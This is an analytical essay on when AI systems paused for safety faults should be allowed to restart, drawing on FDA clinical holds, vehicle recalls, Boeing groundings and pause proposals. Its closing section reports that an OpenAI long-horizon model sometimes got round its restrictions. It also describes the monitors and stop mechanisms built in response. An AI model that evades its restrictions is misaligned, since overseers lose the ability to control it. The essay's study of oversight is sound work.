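The number of holds grew from an average of 557 a year between 2011 and 2016 to 747 in 2022, according to figures the *Wall Street Journal* obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Holds rose by 66% between 2014 and 2021, while applications rose by 43%, so a growing workload explains only part of the increase. For the drug centre alone, Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* gives 380 holds in fiscal year 2022 (259 full and 121 partial), compared with 198 in 2012.

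Holds on gene and cell therapies fell over part of the same period, from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022. In RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024), the FDA's Christopher Joneckis attributes a fall in holds on biological products to earlier meetings with sponsors, new procedures and staff training. He may be right, but fewer holds don't by themselves show that trials became safer. The FDA could also have received better applications, or become more willing to let doubtful trials proceed.

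In January 2026, according to BioWorld, the FDA put two of Regenxbio's gene therapies on hold after doctors found a brain tumour in one person who had received one of them. The agency was still working from a preliminary analysis. A fault in one AI model could similarly justify pausing others built from it, but the pause order should let each model return separately once its developer shows that it does not share the fault.

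In June 2026, the FDA (2026) proposed a pilot programme to reduce the number of holds. Sponsors would work with research institutions to prepare applications for first trials and would submit them in parts. The FDA has asked for public comment before starting the programme, so there are no results yet.

### What unpublished holds hide

The FDA generally cannot disclose confidential information about an application, so the public usually learns of a hold from the sponsor. Companies listed on a stock exchange often have to tell investors, but a university has no shareholders to inform. Snyder and colleagues found 39 cancer holds over six years, while the FDA placed holds on 75 products from only four years of applications. The samples cover different periods and are not directly comparable, but they suggest that many holds never became public.

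Companies also choose how to describe the FDA's concerns. The FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) cites the agency's 2015 analysis of companies' announcements that it had refused to approve a drug. The companies left out 85% of the safety and effectiveness concerns the FDA had raised. Those were refusals to allow sales, not clinical holds, but the incentive to leave out bad news is similar. The FDA had begun publishing its refusal letters but seems to have paused this by November 2026, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

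Without a public record, outsiders cannot tell how often the agency lifted a hold and later had to impose another. That figure would be the most useful one for judging whether approvals prevent mistaken restarts. An AI regulator could publish the date, reason and outcome of every suspension, and whether the system had to stop again within a year, without revealing how the model works.

### One vaccine, two restarts

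On 6 September 2020, AstraZeneca paused its COVID-19 vaccine trials around the world after a volunteer in Britain developed symptoms consistent with transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord that can cause paralysis. The British trial resumed on 12 September, after six days. The American trial remained on clinical hold until 23 October, 47 days after the pause began.

In both countries, the restart came after a regulator decided it was safe. The six-day pause therefore shows that an approval requirement need not keep a system off for long. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) was already supervising the trial in which the volunteer fell ill. Independent reviewers had examined the case and recommended resuming, without concluding that the vaccine was certainly harmless. A document for British volunteers described the neurological illnesses in the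 trial as either unlikely to be connected with the vaccine or having a possible connection that could not be confirmed or ruled out with certainty.

The FDA was in a different position because the American trial had begun only about a week before the pause, and the case had happened abroad, in a trial run by the University of Oxford. Reuters reported at the end of September that the FDA had also asked for data on earlier vaccines that used the same technology. When the hold ended, AstraZeneca announced that the agency had reviewed safety data from all the vaccine's trials worldwide. Neither regulator published a full account of its reasoning, so outsiders cannot compare exactly what each one had seen on a given day.

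The FDA was asking a broader question than the MHRA, and fewer participants in the US trial were waiting for a second dose, so the comparison doesn't show that the FDA wasted six weeks or that the MHRA took a reckless gamble. It also isn't clear that American officials were always slower. On 23 October, Johnson & Johnson announced that it was preparing to resume its own vaccine trial in the United States, 11 days after pausing it over an unexplained illness, though that case involved a different vaccine and a different illness.

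Later events don't settle the matter either. Independent neurologists judged that the vaccine had possibly caused one case of spinal cord inflammation in the trials. In January 2022, the European Medicines Agency's safety committee recommended a warning about very rare cases of transverse myelitis. So the hazard may have been present when the MHRA allowed the restart, but the decision could still have been right because the risk was very small and the world badly needed a vaccine.

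If an AI system operates in several countries and each regulator has to request the same logs in a different format, the last country to receive them will probably be the last to restart the system. The developer could prepare one file for all the regulators, and they could agree in advance to exchange test results. The regulators could still reach different decisions, since a country with good alternatives to the system loses less by waiting.

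### Whether deadlines lead to worse decisions

The AstraZeneca case is a reason to give the reviewer a deadline. Some evidence suggests that deadlines also have drawbacks, although it comes from drug approval decisions rather than clinical holds. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency has agreed to target dates for its reviews. If it misses a date, the drug is not automatically approved, so the deadline puts pressure on the reviewers but leaves the decision to them.

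*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008), found that FDA approvals bunched up in the weeks just before the agency's deadlines for reviewing drugs. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 4.4 times as high.

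Safety withdrawals are rare, so these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true difference could be modest or very large. The drugs may also have differed from the start. Reviewers can approve an obviously good drug early, but a drug with a worrying side effect is likely to take them until the deadline, and it might cause more problems later even if they hadn't hurried.

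FDA staff disputed the findings in a letter to the journal, reporting errors in the data and arguing that the agency's own records did not support the result. Carpenter and his co-authors replied that they had corrected the data and still found an association. In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues published a fuller study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems. It suggested that deadlines might cut short the last stage of discussion, when reviewers deal with the hardest questions.

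The evidence makes it plausible that deadlines cause some bad approvals, but it does not show how many. Deadlines could affect restart decisions differently, because an FDA official who runs out of time on a clinical hold can continue the hold and give reasons, and may prefer to if they fear blame for a death. A deadline would then cause more needless delay rather than more mistaken restarts. A regulator could find out which error is more common by comparing decisions made in the last few days before a deadline with earlier ones, if it recorded the outcomes of both.

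### A clock on the reviewer or approval by silence

Approval by silence adds another danger because a system can restart without even a poor review. Suppose an AI regulator receives requests to restart 100 systems like the heating company's chatbot, 30 of which still have the fault, and misses the deadline for ten of them. On average, three of those ten would restart with the fault.

If the reviewer's silence counts as approval, all ten systems restart. The three faulty ones do $150 million of harm a week and provide $6 million of benefits, a net loss of $144 million. Keeping all ten off until the reviewer responds forgoes $14 million a week in benefits from the seven sound systems. For systems like these, it is much safer to give the reviewer a deadline but keep the systems off if the reviewer misses it. Approval by silence is better only if the share of faulty systems is below the usual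 limit of 4%.

An agency's workload can also change after the legislature writes the rule. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the FDA is still short of staff after a mass departure in 2025. If clinical holds ended whenever the FDA missed its deadline to respond, every unfilled post would make it more likely that a trial restarted without a proper review. When the hold stays in place after a missed deadline, the shortage mainly causes delay, though that also harms patients waiting for a treatment.

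However, a deadline may have little effect if missing it has no consequences. The FDA's duty to telephone the sponsor is a mild consequence, and an AI regulator could face stronger ones without the system restarting automatically. When the deadline passes, the case could move to a named senior official, who would have seven days to decide. If that official also failed to decide, the developer could ask a court to order a decision, though not a particular result. The regulator could also be required to publish how many deadlines it had missed.

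Silence could still settle the smaller question of whether the developer's file is complete. If the regulator didn't identify a gap within 14 days, the 30-day review would count from the day the file arrived. The reviewer could ask for more evidence later, but could no longer delay the review by leaving the file unopened. For difficult cases, the rule should allow one extension with written reasons, so that a reviewer who finds something worrying on day 29 doesn't have to choose between a hurried approval and an unexplained refusal.

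## Restarting after a repair: what product recalls and aircraft groundings show

The FDA can restart a trial on clinical hold with a single decision. A defect in a car or an aircraft may affect thousands of machines that each need a repair, so the rule for restarting must also cover whether people can use them before they are repaired. Americans can usually keep driving a recalled car, but US airlines could not fly the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months.

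### Who may use a recalled car

A carmaker that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the company to describe the defect and its plan for remedying it, though some details can follow later. The U.S. Code lets the company repair the car for free, replace it, or refund its price less depreciation. The company doesn't need NHTSA's approval before it offers the remedy.

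Whether anyone can use the car in the meantime depends on who has it.

| Who has the car | What they may do before the repair |
|---|---|
| A dealer, if the car is new | Offer it for sale, but not deliver it to a buyer |
| A rental company | Stop renting it within 24 hours of the notice, or 48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 of its cars |
| A private owner | Keep driving it |

Recall law is stricter for dealers than for owners, although a pause does less harm to dealers. A dealer loses a few weeks' use of the money tied up in the car, while an owner may have no other way to get to work. Carmakers sometimes advise owners not to drive a particularly dangerous car, but owners can still choose to drive it.

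Rental companies have a useful exception. If the repair isn't available yet but the carmaker has described a temporary change that removes the danger, the company can make that change and rent the car out. Once the proper repair is available, the company must stop renting the car out until the repair is done. An AI regulator could copy this rule. The heating company could bring its chatbot back with humans answering the gas questions, as suggested earlier, on condition that it installs the retrained model as soon as that model passes its tests. Without that condition, the company might never make the repair.

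### How many cars get the repair

NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers recalls by the major carmakers between 2010 and 2022. About 15 months after repairs became available, the carmakers had repaired 61% of the recalled vehicles, excluding those that were scrapped, stolen or abroad.

More recalled cars get repaired when the remedy is available promptly. About 80% of cars were repaired when owners heard within 60 days that a final remedy was available, and about 50% when owners had to wait a year. NHTSA suggests that some owners become frustrated or lose interest after learning they cannot get the repair yet. However, late repairs may also involve cars that are harder to reach. Many of the huge Takata airbag recalls, for example, involved both a shortage of parts and cars up to 20 years old. Mercedes-Benz repaired 12% of its cars in those recalls, compared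 with 70% in its other recalls.

Owners often have to wait for a repair in large recalls. In NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), 79% of the recalls from 2021 to 2025 had a final remedy within two months, but those recalls covered only 53% of the vehicles. According to the agency's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates*, vehicle recalls do not "end" or "expire", so an owner can still get the repair years later. However, the law guarantees a free repair only if the car's first buyer bought it within the 15 years before the recall.

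These figures come from carmakers' own counts, which NHTSA cannot independently verify. If a regulator made restarting an AI system depend on a completion rate, it would need a way to check that rate, such as a query that returns the version each copy is running.

A chatbot on its developer's own servers hardly has this problem, because one update changes the answers for every customer. A downloaded model is more like an old car, because the developer may not know who has a copy, and a user whose copy works well enough has little reason to replace it. A restart order for such a model should specify whether unrepaired copies may keep running and who will look for them.

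### A software repair that reached the cars

Carmakers can now send some repairs over the internet, which makes it much easier to reach every car but doesn't make the repair more likely to work. If all the cars are equally risky, a repair that removes the whole danger but reaches only 61% of them prevents 61% of the harm, while an update that reaches 99% but prevents only three crashes in ten prevents about 30%. NHTSA classes recalls repaired this way as high risk for monitoring purposes, alongside recalls of airbags and school buses.

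In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because of Autosteer, a feature that steers the car within its lane while the driver supervises. Autosteer and adaptive cruise control together make up Autopilot. According to NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume*, Tesla conceded that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla sent out a software update, and drivers could keep using their cars and Autopilot, so the recall involved no pause.

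The update suspends a driver's access to Autopilot for a week if they repeatedly ignore warnings to pay attention. Access then returns automatically, whether or not the driver has become more careful.

The following April, NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot because Tesla had issued the recall. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* records that the agency opened a new inquiry the same day into whether the remedy worked. The agency set out several concerns in a letter to Tesla the next month, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

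- Updated cars had been in 20 crashes. In nine, the car hit something or someone in its path; in six, it lost its grip on the road; and in five, the driver accidentally cancelled the steering while the cruise control stayed on.
- When NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they could find no difference between updated and older software in when the warnings began.
- A setting meant to make it clearer to drivers that the steering had switched off was itself off by default. Drivers could turn it on and off, even while driving.
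- Tesla had since changed how sensitive another part of the remedy was.

In Fortune (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated cars, described the agency as asking Tesla how an optional setting could count as a remedy if it stayed switched off.

Nobody expected the update to prevent every crash, so the 20 crashes don't show that it failed. Judging the update requires an estimate of how many crashes the same amount of driving would have produced without it. If that number was 30, there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing 20 or fewer by luck, so the update probably helped. A total of 20 would be almost no evidence if the expected number was 22. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the miles driven each week on Autopilot, with and without the update. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent.

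These were the right questions, but the agency asked them nearly five months after Tesla announced the recall. If Tesla had filed its prediction and its mileage plan with the update, NHTSA could have started comparing the figures straight away. US law lets the Secretary of Transportation hold a hearing on whether a carmaker's remedy is good enough, and order specific action if it isn't. But the Secretary has to decide to hold the hearing, so the remedy stands if nobody at the agency takes an interest.

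The changed sensitivity shows another difference between software and mechanical parts. A new brake part stays in the car until someone removes it, but any later update can weaken or reverse a software repair. AI developers have the same problem, since training a model on new material can change behaviour they had already corrected.

### Recalls of medical devices that use AI

The FDA divides recalls into three classes by how dangerous the product is. In Class I, using the product has a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death. In Class II, the harm would probably be temporary or reversible, or serious harm is unlikely. In Class III, the product is unlikely to harm anyone's health. Companies start most recalls themselves, but the agency can order one.

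The company then checks whether its customers have received the notice and acted on it. *Recall strategy*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets five levels of "effectiveness check". At level A the company contacts every customer it supplied, at level C it contacts 10% of them, and at level E it contacts none. Under another section, *Termination of a recall*, the FDA ends the recall once the company has made all reasonable efforts and it is reasonable to assume that the product has been removed or corrected.

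Effectiveness checks can show that every hospital installed an update without showing that the update works, because a hospital counts as a success once it installs the update, even if it doesn't fix the problem.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices, such as software that looks for tumours in scans, to the FDA's recall records. It found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. Seventy-nine of the recalls (43%) came within a year of the FDA clearing the device, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. That route usually doesn't require a company to test its device on patients.

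When the study ended in November 2024, 108 of the recalls (59%) were still unresolved, meaning that the FDA had not confirmed that the companies had finished them. Some of these recalls were recent, but 20 had been unresolved for more than three years. Hospitals may still have been using the devices during that time, since a recalled device often stays in use while the company corrects it.

Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical testing had about 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance. A later paper, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found weaker evidence of a link. Companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But for a typical device, the estimated chance of a recall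 within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily.

The causes of recalls matter more for judging a repair. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, counted 162 recalls and traced 42% to software design. In another 23%, the records listed the cause as still under investigation by the company, compared with 9% for recalls of all devices cleared by the same route. Some companies may have found the cause later without updating the record, but any that did not were correcting devices without knowing what had gone wrong.

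Ren and colleagues found that the problems reported most often concerned how people used the device, and 12 of the 43 recalled devices had such reports. A developer that tests its repaired model only on stored scans would not find out whether doctors misread the warning on the screen.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could give some AI devices a clearance that lapses unless the company supplies confirming data. The permission to operate would then expire, instead of the pause. A repaired system could restart on the same terms, with permission to run for 90 days, for example, and for longer only if the data from those 90 days were good.

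### Approving a repair before anything breaks

Changing a medical device can require a new application to the FDA, which could delay a repair unnecessarily. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the agency approve some changes in advance, based on a "predetermined change control plan" that the company submits with its device. According to the FDA's guidance on AI devices, finalized in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, how each will be made and tested, and their risks and benefits.

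Suppose a program finds collapsed lungs on X-rays, and its maker expects hospitals to buy new kinds of scanner. The plan could allow the maker to retrain the program on images from each new scanner, as long as the new version still finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a test set kept out of its training. If it finds 96% and meets the plan's other conditions, the maker can release it without another application. If it finds 93%, the maker records the failure and doesn't release it.

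A pause rule could use such a plan to approve a type of repair in advance. If the fault and the repair both fit the plan's description, the developer could restart as soon as the repaired system passed its tests, without waiting for a new official review. The official would have done most of the review before the incident, without time pressure.

Repeating a test may not show that a fault is fixed, because the faulty version probably passed the same test. For example, a test on X-rays of adults would not reveal that a program misses collapsed lungs in children, before or after the "repair". The plan should require the developer to add cases like those that caused the pause, and to show that the old version fails them and the new one passes. If the fault is one that nobody imagined, the plan cannot cover it, and the developer would need ordinary approval.

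### Two aircraft groundings

A defect in an airliner can kill hundreds of people at once, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sometimes grounds a whole fleet. Two groundings of Boeing aircraft went through the same five stages.

| Stage | Boeing 787 | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 16 January 2013, after a battery fire on a parked aircraft in Boston and a battery failure during a flight in Japan | 13 March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people |
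| Diagnosis | A battery cell short-circuited and overheated; investigators did not establish why | Flight-control software relied on one sensor and kept pushing the nose down when that sensor was wrong |
| Fix | More insulation between cells, and a sealed steel box that vents smoke outside | Software that compares two sensors and pushes less, with new wiring and pilot procedures |
| Validation | Laboratory and flight tests | Simulator sessions, test flights, outside reviews and public comment |
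| Conditional return | From 26 April 2013, for each aircraft with the new battery system | From 18 November 2020, for each aircraft with the new software and wiring that had passed a sensor test and a test flight |

Neither order set a return date. The 787 order didn't describe the repair either, because none existed yet. It barred US airlines from flying the aircraft until they had modified the battery system, or taken other action, using a method that a particular FAA manager had approved. An AI regulator could write the same kind of order on the first day of an emergency. It would keep the system off by default and name the person who could lift the order, but leave the details of the repair until someone understood the fault.

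In both groundings, after the FAA approved a repair, airlines could fly only the aircraft that had received it. For the MAX, the FAA also required new pilot training, including time in a simulator. Its own inspectors, rather than Boeing's staff, certified each newly built aircraft that had been waiting for delivery.

Before the 787 entered service, Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in fewer than 100,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 20,000, so the original analysis was almost certainly wrong, and repeating it on the new battery would have proved little. In March 2013, the FAA approved a test plan with set methods and pass/fail criteria, and FAA engineers took part in the testing.

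Boeing could not fix the cause because nobody had found it. It considered about 80 possible causes, tried to make each less likely, and added the steel box in case a battery failed anyway. In the earlier arithmetic, these changes reduced both *q*, the chance that the hazard remained, and *L*, the expected loss. In January 2014, a battery cell overheated on a 787 parked in Tokyo, and the damage did not spread to the rest of the aircraft. The FAA had therefore allowed a restart with the hazard still present, but after a repair that made it much less dangerous.

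The Boeing 737 MAX fleet kept flying after its first crash, in October 2018, much as recalled cars stay on the road. The FAA told airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault while Boeing worked on the software. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't changed. Because that lifetime would span several decades, there may have seemed to be time for a repair. The second crash came in March 2019, before Boeing had finished the repair. An interim measure that relies on users to respond correctly in an emergency needs testing as much as the final repair does.

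Boeing's first repair was not enough. In June 2019, FAA pilots simulated the failure of a chip in the flight-control computer and found that a pilot could take too long to regain control. The chip failure caused the same dive as the bad sensor readings in the crashes, but a test that fed the repaired software one bad reading would not have revealed it. Boeing then redesigned the system so that the aircraft's two flight-control computers check each other.

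The lack of a return date made it hard for airlines to plan. Boeing kept predicting that the aircraft would soon be back, and airlines sold tickets for flights they later had to cancel. In December 2019, the head of the FAA told Boeing's chief executive that the company's schedule was unrealistic. A fixed date would have been worse, because it would have arrived before the repair was ready. But the agency could have helped airlines plan by publishing a list of the remaining steps and updating it as Boeing completed each one.

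An approved repair is also weak evidence that the rest of the machine is safe. In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight, for reasons unrelated to the software. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected each one, and the first returned about three weeks later. The grounding was short because mechanics could see whether the bolts were loose. An AI pause can be similarly short if the fault is a wrong setting that an engineer can read directly, but not if it is somewhere in the model's weights.

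### When staying off becomes dangerous

In February 2022, Abbott, which supplied about 40% of US infant formula, recalled several products and stopped production at its plant in Sturgis, Michigan. Infants who had drunk formula from the plant had fallen ill with *Cronobacter* infections, and two had died. FDA inspectors found *Cronobacter* and poor hygiene in the plant. The strains did not match the samples available from the sick infants, so it remained unclear whether the formula had caused the illnesses.

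Abbott had stopped production voluntarily, but it could not restart on its own. In May, it agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Abbott had to hire an outside expert, clean the plant and test the plant and its products, under the FDA's supervision. If it later found contamination, it had to tell the agency, trace the source and correct the problem before resuming production.

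By then, the country was short of formula. The data firm Datasembly estimated that 43% of formula products were out of stock in early May, compared with less than 10% in normal times. A hospital in Memphis admitted two children who could not get the special formula they needed. Keeping the plant shut now threatened children's health as well as costing Abbott money.

Abbott's plant restarted on 4 June with a formula for infants who cannot digest ordinary products. Less than two weeks later, heavy rain flooded part of the plant and production stopped until July. Abbott did not resume making Similac, its main brand, there until late August. It had warned that formula would take six to eight weeks to reach shops after a restart.

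The restart calculation treated *B*, the benefit lost in each period, as constant. In Sturgis it grew, because shops and parents had some formula in stock in February and much less by May. If *B* doubles while *L* stays the same, the acceptable chance that the hazard remains also doubles. An authority should therefore recalculate its restart limit during a long pause, even if it has learned nothing new about the fault. It also has to allow for the time between a restart and new supplies reaching customers. If stocks will last ten weeks and new supplies take eight weeks to arrive, the authority has to decide by the end of week two.

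The FDA reduced the harm without reopening the plant by letting Abbott release some special formulas, case by case, to patients who urgently needed them, and by making imports easier. The import measures came in mid-May, three months after the plant closed, although the agency could have foreseen that losing such a large producer would cause trouble. Its commissioner later told Congress that the response had been too slow. When an authority pauses an AI system that many hospitals or benefit offices depend on, it should plan the substitute the same day.

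Restarting the plant did not end the recall. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Termination of an infant formula recall* requires the company to continue until the FDA tells it in writing that it can stop, and gives the agency 15 days to answer a request to end the recall. *Revision of an infant formula recall*, in the same code, lets the agency demand a wider recall or more checks if the company's efforts are seriously deficient. An AI developer might likewise run a repaired model safely on its own servers while faulty copies remain in use elsewhere. A restart order should not release the developer from dealing with those copies.

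### Which checks catch a failed repair

A repair can fail in several ways, and no single check catches them all. The table shows how the cases above apply to the heating company's chatbot.

| How the repair fails | Check that could catch it | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Some copies never receive it | Count the repaired copies and verify the count | Ask the website, app and phone line which version each is running |
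| It doesn't correct the fault | Have outsiders recreate the original harm in new ways | Describe a gas leak in words that no customer has used yet |
| It works in tests but not in use | Compare the rate of harm before and after | Have a gas engineer review a random sample of real answers each week |
| Another fault leads to the same harm | Make other parts fail on purpose | Disconnect the safety manual that the chatbot consults, then ask about gas |
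| A later update undoes it | Repeat the tests on every new version | Block any update that fails the gas questions |

Recall agencies routinely measure how far a remedy has spread, using completion rates and FDA effectiveness checks. That is sensible when the remedy is a well-understood part and the difficulty is finding the owners. When a chatbot that gave dangerous advice runs on the company's own servers, measuring the spread of the fix takes minutes, and the result will nearly always be 100%. A regulator with a limited budget should spend it on outsiders who try to make the chatbot give that advice again.

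The weekly review also needs an error rate from before the pause for comparison. If the company never recorded how often the old chatbot gave bad advice about gas, it won't know whether five bad answers in 10,000 are an improvement. It can still find out by running the old version privately on the same questions, as long as nobody deleted it during the repair.

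## What restart criteria for an AI system should contain

Restart criteria require someone to check that a repair worked before the system returns, because an optional check may be skipped and a failed repair missed. They also set in advance how good the results must be and who will judge them, since people can agree on both more easily before they have seen the results.

### How strict the restart threshold should be

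*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a five-step scheme under which the companies building the most capable AI models would stop and restart work together.

1. The developer or an outside auditor tests a model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in other people's software.
2. If the model fails, the developer stops training and releasing it, holds back similar models and stops publishing related research.
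3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and makes it safer, probably with a third party overseeing the investigation.
5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold.

The trigger threshold is the test result that starts a pause, and the restart threshold is the level of safety that ends it. Alaga and Schuett suggest making the restart threshold stricter than the trigger threshold, so a model that failed one set of tests may have to pass a harder and more varied set before deployment resumes.

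They give little reason for this, but the earlier arithmetic provides one. With the same test and 4% limit, a new system's chance of a fault drops from 5% to about 1% after one pass, while the heating company's paused chatbot needs two passes to get below the limit. The developer has also seen the test the system failed and may have repaired it to pass that test alone, so the second set should contain new questions.

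A gap between the stopping and restart thresholds also keeps a system from switching on and off by chance. If a chatbot had to stop at one dangerous answer in 250 and could return at one in 251, random variation in the measured rate might bring it back one week and stop it the next. The drawback is that the gap needlessly delays the return of a system whose true rate lies between the two thresholds.

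Alaga and Schuett don't specify how high the restart threshold should be. They expect somebody to judge each case as a whole, with some discretion. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for restarting any model found capable of causing a catastrophe. If no repair is good enough, they want the developer to pursue other plans, such as decommissioning. A pause order could therefore set a date by which the developer must either apply to restart the system or begin withdrawing it.

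### The cause, the fix and new faults

The developer should have to identify the cause of the failure. The best evidence comes from testing the system with and without the suspected cause. If the heating company suspects some old boiler manuals in the chatbot's training data, it can train one copy with the manuals and one without. If only the first copy tells customers with a gas leak to relight the boiler, the manuals very probably caused the failure. A statement that "safety training was insufficient" would meet this criterion only nominally, because it would fit almost any fault.

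O'Brien and colleagues also want the developer to find out why its earlier checks missed the problem. If the heating company learns that nobody tested the chatbot on gas leaks, it should look for other untested emergencies.

The causes of some failures will stay unknown. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett judged that research into the inner workings of models was too slow to be practical during a pause. When a cause is unknown, the criteria need to require a safeguard that limits the harm instead, like the steel box around the 787's battery.

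The fix must also work on the original failure and on variants of it. Models don't always repeat a failure in the same situation, so the developer first needs to know how often the old version fails. Suppose the old chatbot gives dangerous advice in 30% of replays. Without any repair, it would still pass a single replay 70% of the time, and its chance of passing every replay would fall below 5% only at nine replays.

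Outsiders could write variants that describe a gas leak in another language, with spelling mistakes, or as a smell of rotten eggs. A developer could meet the criterion without fixing the chatbot, either by blocking the exact sentence in the complaint or by writing variants so easy that the faulty version would pass.

The developer should rerun all the old tests to show that the repair has created no new fault, and should report each topic separately because a small drop in the overall score can hide a large drop on one topic. Suppose the chatbot's score on 10,000 questions slips from 96.0% to 95.8%. The whole drop could come from 100 questions about carbon monoxide, where the score has fallen from 95% to 75%.

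Faults can also return through the company's own files. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) examines what AI systems leave behind after an organisation withdraws them, including wrong outputs that staff have filed as facts. If the old chatbot marked gas complaints as "resolved: boiler relit" and the company trains the new version on those records, the new version may learn to give the same advice. The company should find and correct such records before retraining.

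### Monitoring, fallback and stopping again

A monitor counts as in place if it covers the system's real use, detects the fault and alerts somebody who can act. A dashboard that nobody reads at night does not meet this criterion. The developer can show that the monitor works by planting fake failures without warning the people on duty and timing their response.

Restart criteria should state what share of use the monitor must cover and for how long, because coverage is easy to overstate. OpenAI's monitoring of its research used to concentrate on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. In August 2026, the company extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) and all testing that gave its more capable models tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical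 capabilities* (2026). It estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, so a developer under pressure to save money might cut coverage back after a restart.

The developer also needs a fallback and a way to stop the system again, both tested in a timed drill on the live system at a busy hour. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI has a mechanism that stops the output of a research workload within 35 seconds of an instruction. A fallback can be weaker than it looks on paper. Frimpong warns that people may lose their skills while a system does their work and don't automatically regain them once the system is gone. If the company's phone staff have not handled a gas call for two years, the drill should include gas calls.

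Conditions for stopping again should be numbers or events that the duty staff can recognise without a meeting. A promise to stop "if serious problems emerge" leaves staff to argue about what counts as serious while the problem is happening. OpenAI's August rules are more definite. If the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so the burden of persuasion is on whoever wants to continue.

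### The approver and the record

The criteria should name one person who decides whether to restart the system, and a deputy. That person needs the authority to refuse, pay that doesn't depend on the launch date, and the raw test results, because an approver who sees only the product team's summary isn't really independent of that team.

Alaga and Schuett describe four options for who could decide on a restart: each developer for itself, the developers collectively, an auditor or a regulator. They find a single auditor for several companies particularly promising because it would apply the same tests to all of them. However, they doubt that developers would readily give an auditor so much power. Letting competitors vote on one another's restarts might break competition law.

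Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The advisers can be independent of the product team, but the leaders who decide are also responsible for the company's revenue. A stricter version would let the advisers keep a system off unless the board overruled them in writing.

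The last item is a written record, which should contain the criteria, the date the approver fixed them, the exact version tested, every result including the failures, and any dissent. The date matters because a developer that writes its criteria after seeing the results can always meet them.

Frimpong proposes a checklist of auditable evidence for withdrawn systems to prevent "paper compliance". It includes preserving the system's past decisions, reviewing the incident, repairing the harm and naming who remains accountable. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows why the evidence should cover the people harmed. The tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. In 2021, after it had stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. A heating company that repairs its chatbot should likewise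 have to contact every customer who received the bad advice, since some may still have a leak.

### OpenAI's restart in July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one of the company's own restarts in some detail. OpenAI had built a model that could work alone for very long periods and had given some of its staff access. The model sometimes got round its restrictions in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access.

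During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows the sequence of a model's actions, because steps that are each acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may then let the model continue.

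OpenAI then replayed a "small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, on 20 July, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

This restart meets several of the criteria. The tests came from real failures, and OpenAI found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in actual use. The monitor could also stop the model again. But the user who decides whether a paused session may continue is usually the person who wants the task finished, so the decision is not independent.

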